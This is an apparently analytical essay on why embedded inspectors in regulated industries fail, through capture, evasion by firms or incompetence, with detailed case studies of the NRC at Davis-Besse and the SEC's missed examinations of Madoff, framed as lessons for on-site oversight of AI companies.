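# Capture and evasion of on-site inspectors in regulated industries, and what they predict for AI companies

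## What on-site oversight is, and how it can fail

On-site oversight means checking a firm from inside its premises. A government agency or other outside body sends people to the plant, bank or mine to watch the work, question the staff and read the firm's records. They may stay for anywhere from days to years. An embedded overseer is someone who works inside an organisation for long stretches to check it on behalf of an outside body. The best-known examples are the inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear power plants and the examiners who for many years had offices inside the largest American banks. AI companies are the newest setting. In 2026 outside evaluators began working inside some of them with access close to an employee's, and bills in the US Congress would send in government inspectors as well.

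On-site inspectors have not reliably prevented disasters. An industry can "capture" its regulator, a firm can hide evidence from an honest inspector, and an inspector can report a problem that nobody then fixes. People tend to blame capture. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the oil spills and mine explosions that followed, observers seemed to find it everywhere, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) remark in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. These observers were sometimes right, but the remedy depends on the kind of failure. Rotating inspectors between sites, for example, does little against a company that falsifies its records.

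### Why regulators put people inside firms

A regulator without inspectors on site has to rely on the firm's records. Until the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, sent inspectors to plants from five regional offices. According to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, those inspectors spent about a quarter of their time at the plants. The NRC therefore had to rely heavily on the owners' competence and the accuracy of their documents. Even at the plants, inspectors spent most of their time on documents. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) put direct observation of work at roughly a fifth of a visiting inspector's hours on site. Together, the two figures imply that inspectors spent about one-twentieth of their time,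 or two hours in a forty-hour week, watching anyone run or repair a reactor.

Even honest documents can be incomplete. A test record carries a result and a signature, but it may not show whether the technician had calibrated the instrument or put the equipment back into service correctly. The NRC wanted its new on-site inspectors to follow whole tests, from calibration to return to service. Inspectors also learn some things that no document would record. According to the NRC, inspectors stationed at nuclear plants take safety complaints from employees. In the 1860s, Hugh McCulloch became the first head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks. In a passage that the OCC reproduces in its own history, he said a good examiner could tell from the bearing of a bank's officers, "and even its very atmosphere", whether they ran it faithfully.

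On-site inspectors can also respond faster. Greher and colleagues describe a case in which a reactor shut down late at night and the plant called an inspector at home. The inspector drove back, assessed the situation and told NRC headquarters that there was no serious problem. An inspector based at a regional office would have had to travel to the plant first.

The effect of all this on safety is less clear. Inspectors' hours certainly changed, with the first ones stationed at plants spending about 95 percent of their working time on site and a little over half of it inspecting. But GAO noted that the NRC had no definitive way to measure whether its inspections worked. Plant owners were enthusiastic about the new inspectors but would not say that they made the plants safer.

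### Four arrangements

The periodic examination is the oldest of the four arrangements in common use. Congress wrote it into the National Banking Act of 1864. An examiner arrives, judges the bank's condition as of a particular date, and leaves. Smaller American banks still get a yearly examination of this kind. Its obvious weakness is that no examiner is present between visits. Early examiners also had too little time at each bank. According to the OCC, one examiner had 90 banks in seven states in 1887, and examiners were sometimes tempted to rush so as not to miss the train.

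Visiting inspectors also come and go, but they come more often and for narrower purposes. One example is the NRC's regional inspectors, whose work expanded with the industry after the first commercial reactor opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. An operating plant typically received about two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days. Visiting inspectors can compare the many plants they see, and specialists in welding or radiation protection can cover a whole region. But it is hard for them to surprise a plant. NRC officials told GAO that announcing a visit made little difference, because managers could generally predict the date and inspectors could take half an hour to get through the gate.

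A resident inspector is a government inspector permanently assigned to one site. The arrangement began as a trial in 1974, with two inspectors covering four nuclear sites, and became a national programme in 1978. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 sped up its expansion, and by 1981 every operating nuclear site had residents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Residents walk the plant without an escort, read the control-room logs and watch repairs.

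At the largest banks the equivalent is a dedicated team, which supervises a single firm all year round. The practice dates from the late 1980s. According to the OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision*, the OCC embedded examiners in the 11 largest banks after a wave of bank failures showed that remote monitoring could not replace on-site examination. Teams later replaced single examiners. At the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the biggest financial firms, each team had between eight and 21 people in 2014, not counting specialists in particular kinds of risk, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017). The paper also shows that these teams spent about 55 percent of their hours at the banks in 2014, down from roughly 90 percent over the previous decade. Remote access to the banks' systems had made it less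 necessary to work there, and the New York Fed wanted its analysts to work more closely with one another and to be more independent.

From the start, the worry was that inspectors would lose their independence. In 1977 the NRC compared four options, ranging from one inspector near a cluster of plants to round-the-clock monitoring of every control room. It chose a full-time inspector at each site, which would more than double the hours on site and cost about 30 percent more. It recognised that this option posed the greatest risk to objectivity, because a single inspector would deal with the same people every day. A House of Representatives committee called some loss of objectivity a "natural outgrowth" of such contact, whatever the inspector's character.

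According to GAO, the longer inspectors stay at a plant, the more they may think of themselves as part of it. They may begin to defend it against outsiders, because they hear a question about the plant as a question about their own judgement. The NRC responded with a code of conduct that covered even the clubs an inspector's wife joined and the best friends the children made. Limited tours of duty were another safeguard, but GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) found that a resident inspector needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully, so moving everyone after five years meant losing a good part of each posting to learning.

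### Capture, from Stigler to Kwak

The modern theory of capture starts with an economist, George Stigler, and an article of 1971, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The mechanism is about organisation. A handful of firms with a great deal at stake can lobby, fund campaigns and offer jobs to former officials. Millions of consumers with a few dollars each at stake mostly do not organise, or even follow the issue. Faced with both groups, as ProMarket (2021) summarises the argument, politicians side with the producers. (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.)

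Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, and even sympathetic readers now say so. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman defends the broader insight in a less absolute form. Stigler's theory also fits inspection poorly, because he had in mind firms that want regulation to keep competitors out, while the fear about inspectors is that they will enforce too little. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which the rules stay on the books but industry influence weakens their application.

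Their general definition of capture is stricter than everyday use. Regulation must turn, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore be able to say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Neither a motive nor a gain to the industry is enough, since mistakes, coincidence or bureaucratic drift can produce the same gain.

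In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it is evidence only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to.

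Besides bribes and job offers, shared outlook and social ties can sway an inspector with a desk inside the firm. The law professor James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), called this influence cultural capture and described three channels for it. Regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and find it hard to act against people they meet every week. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new federal consumer-protection bureau to a large financial firm, where an executive mistook someone in the room for one of the visitors. That person, who worked for the firm's regular regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

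Most of Kwak's evidence comes from studies of people who were not regulating anyone. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though platoons were assigned at random. Players in a bargaining game made better offers to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" more or less at random. These effects are real, but the stakes were small, and Kwak acknowledges these limits. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from officials' sincere belief that light regulation serves the public. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak fully conceded the problem of proving that cultural capture occurs.

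The two definitions also differ on intent. An inspector might go easy on a plant after five years in a small town, even though nobody at the plant tried to bring this about. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, but the looser definition would. The looser definition is more useful for judging whether inspection works, because a lenient inspector misses the same things whether or not the firm intended it. The strict definition matters when deciding whether to blame the firm.

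### Telling capture from evasion and incompetence

Evasion is action by the inspected firm that keeps an honest inspector from seeing or understanding what matters. Incompetence and understaffing can make oversight fail without any action by the firm. In the 1980s the OCC lost a fifth of its examiners through attrition, under hiring limits that two administrations had imposed, just as the number of troubled banks was rising. That shortage can explain what examiners missed even if no bank influenced or deceived them. Poor training can also cause inspectors to miss problems. GAO found that the NRC trained all resident inspectors assigned to pressurised-water reactors, a common type, on a simulator of one manufacturer's design, regardless of who had built their plant.

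A missed fault nearly always saves the firm money at first, whether the inspector was friendly, deceived or exhausted, so the firm's benefit is weak evidence of why the inspector missed it. False alarms are better evidence, because an unskilled inspector should raise some as well as miss faults, while a captured one should raise very few.

The firm's and the agency's files provide better evidence. Evasion leaves traces in the firm's own papers, such as a second set of records or instructions to staff about what not to mention. Incompetence or understaffing can show up in inspectors' workloads and training, and in whether the agency missed similar faults at firms with which its inspectors had no ties. The strongest sign of capture is that an inspector showed in a draft or email that they understood the evidence, then dropped the point more because of their relationship with the firm than because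 of the facts.

Having a different team repeat an inspection can also help show why a problem was missed. In the late 1970s the NRC set up a headquarters team to repeat some inspections with larger samples and compare its results with those of the regional staff. If a new team finds a problem that the resident inspector missed in the same records, the cause is the resident's familiarity or lack of skill. If the new team misses it too, the records or the inspection procedure become more suspect. Evaluating inspectors' objectivity was one of the headquarters team's three official purposes, but by early 1980 it had not yet tried to assess objectivity directly. Three years later, GAO still found that the NRC had only limited means of measuring it.

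In practice, the causes of failure overlap. An inspector who trusts the managers asks fewer questions, so the managers need to hide less. An overstretched agency relies on the firm's own account of itself. A large volume of documents can also conceal problems, and Kwak cites research on interest groups that deliberately overwhelm regulators with complex information. But the New York Fed's teams found the volume of bank reports a challenge in the ordinary course of business, so a large volume is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

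### The four steps

For oversight to change anything, four things have to happen in order.

1. The overseer gets access to the evidence. Evasion does its damage here, and so does a shortage of hours.
2. The overseer recognises what the evidence means. This takes training and time, as well as enough distance to doubt a plausible explanation. One early resident feared that the NRC's "cookbook" procedures left too little time to look into anything else, so that inspectors might overlook significant problems.
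3. The overseer reports it, and the report reaches the top without anyone softening it. At the largest banks, a serious finding may go through the team, a risk department, senior managers and a Federal Reserve committee before the bank receives it in writing. Each reader can correct a mistake, and each can also take the edge off.
4. Someone with authority acts. In 1979 NRC officials could not agree on what a resident should do on seeing, during an accident, that a safety valve was open when it should be closed. Some thought that the resident should only observe. Others thought that the resident should at least speak up.

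If each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, about a third of all problems would still get lost along the way. Putting a person on site mainly helps with access, and somewhat with recognition, since the person comes to know the place. It does not by itself make anyone act, and long familiarity may make the reporting worse. The cases that follow are compared by how far the evidence got through these steps and what stopped it.

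## Davis-Besse, 2002: resident inspectors and a corroding reactor lid

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station on Lake Erie in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner liner to hold back the cooling water. GAO, in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), called this the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. The NRC's resident inspectors were at the plant while the hole was growing and knew about nearly every sign of it.

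The inspectors could read the plant's reports, and a company official said he had shown one of them photographs of rust on the lid, so access was not the main problem. It is harder to explain why the inspectors made so little of these signs, and why NRC headquarters, which suspected a different fault in the same lid, let the reactor run seven weeks past the agency's own deadline.

### How the hole formed

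The reactor keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it does not boil. Operators dissolve boric acid in the water to help control the nuclear reaction. Boric acid corrodes carbon steel, so the builders lined the inside of the reactor vessel with stainless steel. The outside is unlined because the water should never reach it.

The lid, which engineers call the vessel head, is an 80-ton cap of carbon steel about 6.6 inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it, and most of them hold the control rods that can shut down the reactor. The nozzles were made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack under stress in hot water. At Davis-Besse, three nozzles cracked right through, and water seeped out.

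Escaping water usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do little damage. But if some of the water stays liquid, the acid in it becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates. In tests simulating nozzle leaks, such solutions corroded steel at up to four inches a year, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002). Only a few people at the NRC knew about these tests.

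Workers found the hole by accident, after checking the nozzles for cracks and finding some (NRC inspection team, 2002). On 5 March they were machining out the bottom of a cracked nozzle when the machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped against its neighbour because much of the steel around it was gone. After clearing away the boric acid, they saw a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide that reached the liner. The liner was at most 0.38 inches thick and was not designed to hold pressure. It had bulged by about an eighth of an inch.

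If the liner had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and only the emergency systems could have kept the fuel from melting. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the lid failed, but warned that the estimate was very uncertain. It also rated the matter "red", the most serious of its four categories, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In a later analysis that also counted faults in the plant's emergency cooling, the NRC put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand over a year, roughly a hundred times the plant's normal risk.

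### Who saw the warning signs

The corrosion went unnoticed for at least four years. Plant staff saw all of the signs first, and usually found an explanation for them.

One sign was a loss of water that the plant's staff could not explain. Until mid-1998 it was about 0.06 gallons a minute, which was normal, but it then rose to as much as 0.8. In 1999 the staff shut the plant, found a faulty relief valve that explained most of the loss, and repaired it. The unexplained leak afterward was still 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, at least two and a half times the old level. NRC inspectors knew this but did not pursue it, because the legal limit was one gallon a minute. The inspectors' report called the company's efforts to reduce the leak effective.

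Boric acid was also spreading through the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Before 1998, staff seldom had to clean the building's air coolers. Between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned them 28 times, and after the final shutdown they removed 15 five-gallon buckets of boric acid. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, made the cleaning part of routine maintenance. The NRC knew about the cleaning but did not think it called for extra inspections.

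The building's radiation monitors normally needed new filters once a month, but between 1998 and 2002 boric acid clogged them hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters also collected dark particles of iron oxide, or rust, which meant that carbon steel was corroding somewhere in the building. NRC inspectors wrote about this in the summer and autumn of 1999, crediting the company with aggressive attempts to find the cause and calling the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

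According to GAO, the resident inspectors knew about all the signs of leakage. It is less clear what their superiors knew. The NRC's Inspector General, whose independent office investigates the agency from within, looked into this in 2003. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) sets out the findings and the agency's answers. The residents had given the regional office in Illinois numerous accounts of leakage and corrosion. Managers there had also read inspection reports describing the problem when they planned their work for the April 2000 refuelling outage, but they sent nobody to check whether the company had carried out its plan to fix it.

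Yet the regional branch chief who supervised oversight of the lid inspection in that outage told investigators he had not known about the leakage. Inspector General Hubert Bell partly explained why in a memo to the NRC's chairman, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004). He wrote that the resident inspector had reported the conditions to his regional manager, but that the information never reached the other managers who should have evaluated it.

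Every warning sign had a harmless explanation, which made it easier to stop asking questions. A valve had leaked, and so had the flanges, the bolted joints above the lid, which could account for the boric acid on top of it. Staying under the leak limit was also falsely reassuring. The NRC had set the limit in 1973 according to what instruments could then measure, and the company later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit.

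A reform in the spring of 2000 also made the signs less visible. The NRC adopted a new oversight system that restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the leak, which was within the limit, no longer appeared in them. The plant's ratings under the new system were green, the best colour, until the hole was discovered. The regional office regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and was busy with plants it considered worse. Its post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for nearly all of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which included the April 2000 outage, when someone might have examined the lid closely.

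Staff at NRC headquarters, by contrast, knew that boric acid could corrode a reactor lid. In 1988, after two plants found such corrosion on their lids, the NRC asked operators to set up programmes against it. An internal memo of December 1994 concluded that water leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the lid. But NRC staff believed that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous, and that operators walking round to look for deposits would notice it well before then. France, which took the cracking more seriously, required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling. At Davis-Besse, staff had to look through 18 small openings known as mouse-holes. FirstEnergy had put off enlarging the access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

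The inspectors knew about the rust in Ohio but did not understand the danger, and the specialists who did were unaware of the rust. The regional inspector who oversaw the examination of the lid in 2000 told GAO that he was unaware of the NRC's letters and bulletins on boric acid, although the agency issued only about six such documents a year on all subjects.

### The photographs of April 2000

During the April 2000 outage, plant staff opened *Condition Report No 20000782*, an internal report about boron buildup on the lid. It came with photographs showing rust-coloured deposits that had flowed out of the mouse-holes. A FirstEnergy official later said he had shown the report to one of the two resident inspectors.

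That inspector told GAO that he did not remember seeing it, but had no reason to doubt the official. He said the photographs would not have worried him at the time, because he did not know what rust mixed with boric acid might mean and would have assumed that the company would deal with the lid before restarting the reactor. The second resident said that he reviewed all such reports but did not remember this one. He thought he would have drawn the same conclusion, since the company planned to clean the lid. The Inspector General, however, found that both residents had reviewed the report without recognising its significance.

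The cleaning crew left some of the boron deposits on the lid because the company's restart schedule limited how long they could work. The work orders and later reports nevertheless indicated that the cleaning was done. The remaining boron hid the leak underneath, and plant staff understood that nobody could check the nozzles properly through it.

According to the Inspector General, the residents did not pass the condition report to their managers, so it played no part in headquarters' decision about the plant in November 2001. Bell argued that they would have recognised the report's importance if headquarters had told them more about its work on leaks and corrosion. This seems right, although GAO doubted that more inspectors would have helped. Plants produce several hundred problem reports a month, and an inspector has to decide which few to pursue. A report about boron, at a plant with a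 good record and a cleaning already planned, would not have stood out.

The residents took the company's word that it would clean the lid, but they seem to have missed the danger more through ignorance than through long familiarity with the plant's staff. The engineers at headquarters, who did not work alongside the staff, had not thought of corrosion either, and one of them said that it "was not on the radar screen". The plant's staff had a similar blind spot. They knew that nozzles would crack eventually, but they expected older plants to have the problem first, according to the company's own review, as described by Nuclear Engineering International.

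### The shutdown order

The NRC nearly found the hole earlier, while looking for something else. In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the reactor's nozzles as well as along them. If a crack goes all the way around, the pressure inside the reactor can shoot the nozzle out of the lid. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 reactors of this general type. It asked the operators of the 12 at greatest risk to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting would be safe. Operators had to shut a reactor down to inspect its nozzles.

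By mid-November the other 11 had inspected, agreed to do so by the deadline or, in one case, won a delay of 19 days. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling outage at the end of March 2002. To justify this, it relied largely on the condition of the nozzles in its 1996, 1998 and 2000 inspections, and sent photographs that NRC staff found too poor to be convincing. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and the company hardly denied that Davis-Besse probably had them too. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, quotes an NRC note of 8 November in which a company vice-president acknowledged a "high likelihood" of leaks. The plant's licence allowed no leaking nozzles, but the company's own analysis later that month estimated that between one and nine were leaking.

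*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the Inspector General's first report on the case, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut down the plant by the end of the year. He wrote in the covering memo that running any longer without an inspection was "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November the draft went to the five commissioners who head the NRC, with notice that the staff intended to issue it after five working days.

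On 27 November, on the director's instructions, a senior manager told FirstEnergy's nuclear president about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. That afternoon the company offered to shut down by 16 February, the earliest date it could have new fuel, to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit to slow the cracking, and to have an operator ready to start the emergency cooling by hand. One NRC official later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". Staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but after accepting the offer they found out that the company had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

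On 28 November, 12 to 16 NRC staff met to consider the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or go ahead with the order, three people chose the order. For the second, the manager running the meeting asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would blow out, or anything else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The next day the three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order.

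The second question was much easier for the company. The draft order was based on the argument that nobody could be confident in the lid without inspecting it, so the lack of information was a reason to shut down. When staff were asked whether they expected an accident within weeks, that lack of information helped the company, because few engineers would predict the imminent failure of a particular nozzle they had never been able to examine.

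The NRC's numbers did not clearly support the delay either. Staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and used the company's estimate of a 1 in 370 chance that such a loss would damage the core. Multiplied together, these gave an added risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under the guidance it was using, the NRC would generally refuse any change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year. NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks, and calculated it at about 1 in 200,000 for that period. But guidance on temporary changes suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, added that the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion, and that it was so uncertain that its value was questionable.

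The agency gave way partly because its deadline was hard to defend. Staff had picked 31 December to give operators time to arrange inspections. When the commissioners' assistants asked why a plant that was safe on that day would be unsafe on 5 January, the staff had no good answer, though the same objection would apply to any date.

Another reason was that many staff, as they told the Inspector General, were unwilling to act against a company without certain proof of a violation. But the proof was under the reactor's insulation, and they could get it only by shutting the reactor down, which GAO called a Catch-22. In its 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. A senior official said that the agency feared litigation and wanted to be sure of winning before it acted. That fear was unnecessary in this case, because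 FirstEnergy's nuclear president had told the director that the plant would close voluntarily before the deadline if the NRC's engineers remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough.

### The dispute over the company's finances

The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had told NRC officials what it would cost to shut down twice within a few months, and had raised practical difficulties, including a shortage of inspection equipment and a possible effect on the winter electricity supply. The director of the reactor office acknowledged that his staff took costs into account, as long as safety did not suffer. Reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the NRC's official goals at the time. The Inspector General also found that the agency had in effect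 demanded absolute proof of danger, had not properly understood what the company was offering, and had kept no record of its reasoning.

Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied within ten days on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003), he accepted part of one finding, about the poor records and the misunderstanding over the operator, and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, and had considered costs only after satisfying themselves about safety. He added that the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He also said that the cracks workers found in February were within the range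 staff had predicted, and that it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the hole, which nobody had known about.

Meserve was right about the cracks. Only one of the 24 ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. The hole was also there well before the argument about the deadline began. An inspection in December would have found it seven weeks sooner, but the lid had already been corroding for at least four years, so the missed signs mattered more than the delay.

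His argument that the staff was unanimous is weaker, because it describes only the second vote. An NRC official gave the same defence in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), saying that managers had not overridden any staff and that the staff was unanimous about safety. Neither mentioned that three people had first voted to shut the plant. Meserve's reply also does not explain why a risk estimate above the agency's own guidelines was acceptable.

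GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim that the agency based its decision on money. The NRC had kept no minutes of the meeting on 28 November, or even a list of who attended, and it did not send the company its written reasons until a year later. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

The decision looks more like capture than the residents' conduct does. Officials wrote down that the plant should close, heard from the company and changed their minds. But capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense would be hard to show. The company's pressure was open, and the agency's own rules required staff to weigh costs. Fear of losing in court and the weak case for the shutdown date could have led to the same result without capture. The record does show that the burden of proof moved from the company to the regulator within about two weeks,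 and that this suited the company.

### Penalties and reforms

The NRC's own task force reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the agency, the company and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks. It also blamed the company for giving safety problems too little attention, and the NRC for not putting together what it already knew about the plant. GAO reached a similar view of the inspections in 2004 and said that the process behind the delayed shutdown lacked credibility. In a May 2004 letter, the NRC objected that GAO's draft was not balanced. It argued, among other things, that a regulator has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information.

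FirstEnergy had not supplied it. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC when arguing for the delay. The two-year shutdown had cost the company far more, roughly $640 million in repairs, operations and replacement electricity.

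Juries also convicted David Geisen, a former engineering manager at the plant, in 2007 and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, in 2008 for their part in misleading the NRC. Geisen's jury acquitted a contractor who was tried with him. In January 2006 the NRC had barred Geisen from the nuclear industry for at least five years. His lawyers fought the ban in filings such as *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Geisen's Motion to Compel*. An NRC licensing board overturned it in 2009 because it was not persuaded that he had known his statements were false.

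The company's deception helps to explain why headquarters knew so little about the state of the lid in November 2001. But the company had not hidden the leak, the coolers or the rusty filters from the inspectors, who still did nothing about them. Their inaction came from ignorance, which would have remained even if the company had been more honest.

The NRC first ordered operators to examine their reactor lids much more thoroughly and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. It also made broader changes. Inspectors took a course on keeping a "questioning attitude", based on the report into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. They also had to follow up three to six of a plant's problems in depth each year, and resident inspectors had to report every six months on trends in the plant's equipment.

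Bell complained that most of this was about boric acid, when the deeper problem was that parts of the NRC did not talk to one another. The criticism was fair on the whole, but the trend reports deserve more credit than he gave them. Residents must use them to report small recurring problems, even when each one is within the limits. If the rule had existed in 2000, 28 cleanings of the air coolers would have been an obvious thing to report.

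By March 2004, when the NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart, the agency had carried out 21 of its task force's 51 recommendations. It rejected two further recommendations from GAO. GAO wanted the NRC to look for early signs that a company's attitude to safety was getting worse, but the NRC said this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO also wanted specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient.

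## The SEC's examinations of Bernard Madoff, 1992 to 2008

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stockbrokers and investment advisers, never stationed anyone at Bernard Madoff's firm in New York. Its examiners visited and asked for records, whereas the inspectors at Davis-Besse worked at the plant every day. Between 1992 and 2006, SEC staff carried out three examinations and two investigations that touched on Madoff's investment business, but did not discover that it was a fraud.

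Madoff confessed in December 2008, and within a week the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, was investigating how the agency had missed his fraud. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. Their report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009, OIG-509), describes at length the agency's missed chances to catch him. Unusually for an inquiry of this kind, the investigators looked hard for corruption and found none.

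### The fraud, and the check that would have exposed it

Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and limited losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Their statements listed trades that had never taken place. When clients withdrew money, Madoff paid them with other clients' money, which is how a Ponzi scheme works. Much of the money came from feeder funds, which collected it from their own investors. Ponzitracker's *Madoff Recoveries Top $10 Billion After $497 Million Settlement* puts the estimated losses at $17.5 billion. Madoff also ran a real and well-known business as a market maker, a firm that buys and sells shares all day so that others can trade.

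Usually one company manages a client's money and another holds it, so the client can compare the two companies' records. Madoff's firm did both jobs, as American Banker's *SEC Custody Rules Anti-Madoff* points out, so nearly everything a client or examiner saw came from Madoff himself.

Outside records did exist. Almost every share trade between American brokers goes through the National Securities Clearing Corporation. Its sister company, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), records how many shares each firm holds on any given day. If Madoff was holding shares for his clients, DTC's records, which he could not alter, should have listed at least as many shares for his firm as he held for them.

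Consultants working for Kotz tried a check of this kind in 2009, using client statements from the SEC's own files. They checked the statements of a single feeder-fund manager, Kingate, for four trading days in March 2005. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) shows that, for every stock they checked on every day, Madoff had reported more trading to Kingate alone than his whole firm had done in American markets.

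Madoff could have replied that he traded in Europe, as he told examiners. Missing shares would have been harder to explain, because he would have had to name a foreign company that held them, and the SEC could then have contacted it. The consultants concluded that such checks would "likely" have uncovered the scheme. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate more firmly that they would have. The consultants' caution seems right, since a mismatch exposes a fraud only if someone follows it up. SEC staff twice received outside replies that did not fit Madoff's story and pursued neither.

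### 1992: the associates get the attention

The first complaint concerned Avellino & Bienes, an unregistered firm that offered "100%" safe investments with high and very steady returns. In the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Memorandum of Interview* (2009), a lawyer on the case recalled that one of the first questions was whether the firm was registered. SEC staff also suspected a Ponzi scheme. They then learned that the firm had placed all its customers' money with Madoff, who claimed to have gone years without a loss.

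The staff made sure that every customer of Avellino & Bienes got their money back, but did not investigate Madoff. They seem not to have considered that he might have repaid those customers with other clients' money.

Examiners visited Madoff's firm in 1992 and looked at DTC records, but they got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC. Kotz thought there was "an excellent chance" that asking DTC directly would have ended the fraud that year. The examiners' memo also did not reach everyone on the investigation. One person who had worked on the investigation told the SEC Office of Inspector General that he "never would have seen" the memo, because it came from a different branch.

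### Two teams at one firm

In May 2001 the trade publication *MAR/Hedge* and the weekly *Barron's* both asked how Madoff's returns could be so steady. The SEC's inspections office in Washington did not follow up on the articles. Two years later, a hedge fund manager whom the office's staff considered highly credible sent it a complaint. He wrote that too few options were traded in Chicago to account for the trades Madoff claimed to be making there, and that nobody else could reproduce the returns. He also passed on reports that Madoff's auditor was a related party.

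The Washington office took more than six months to open an examination. By then the SEC's Enforcement Division had sent it a separate tip about front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's large order. The examiners planned to look for little else, although the hedge fund manager had not mentioned front-running. The examiners' managers told Kotz's office that they chose it because it was their group's area of expertise. In January 2004 at least one of these managers telephoned the complainant's firm and discussed the steady returns and the options, but the plan did not change, and some of the examiners never saw the complaint.

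The plan included one outside check. The team drafted a letter, dated 17 December 2003, asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulatory body, for data on Madoff's trades. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

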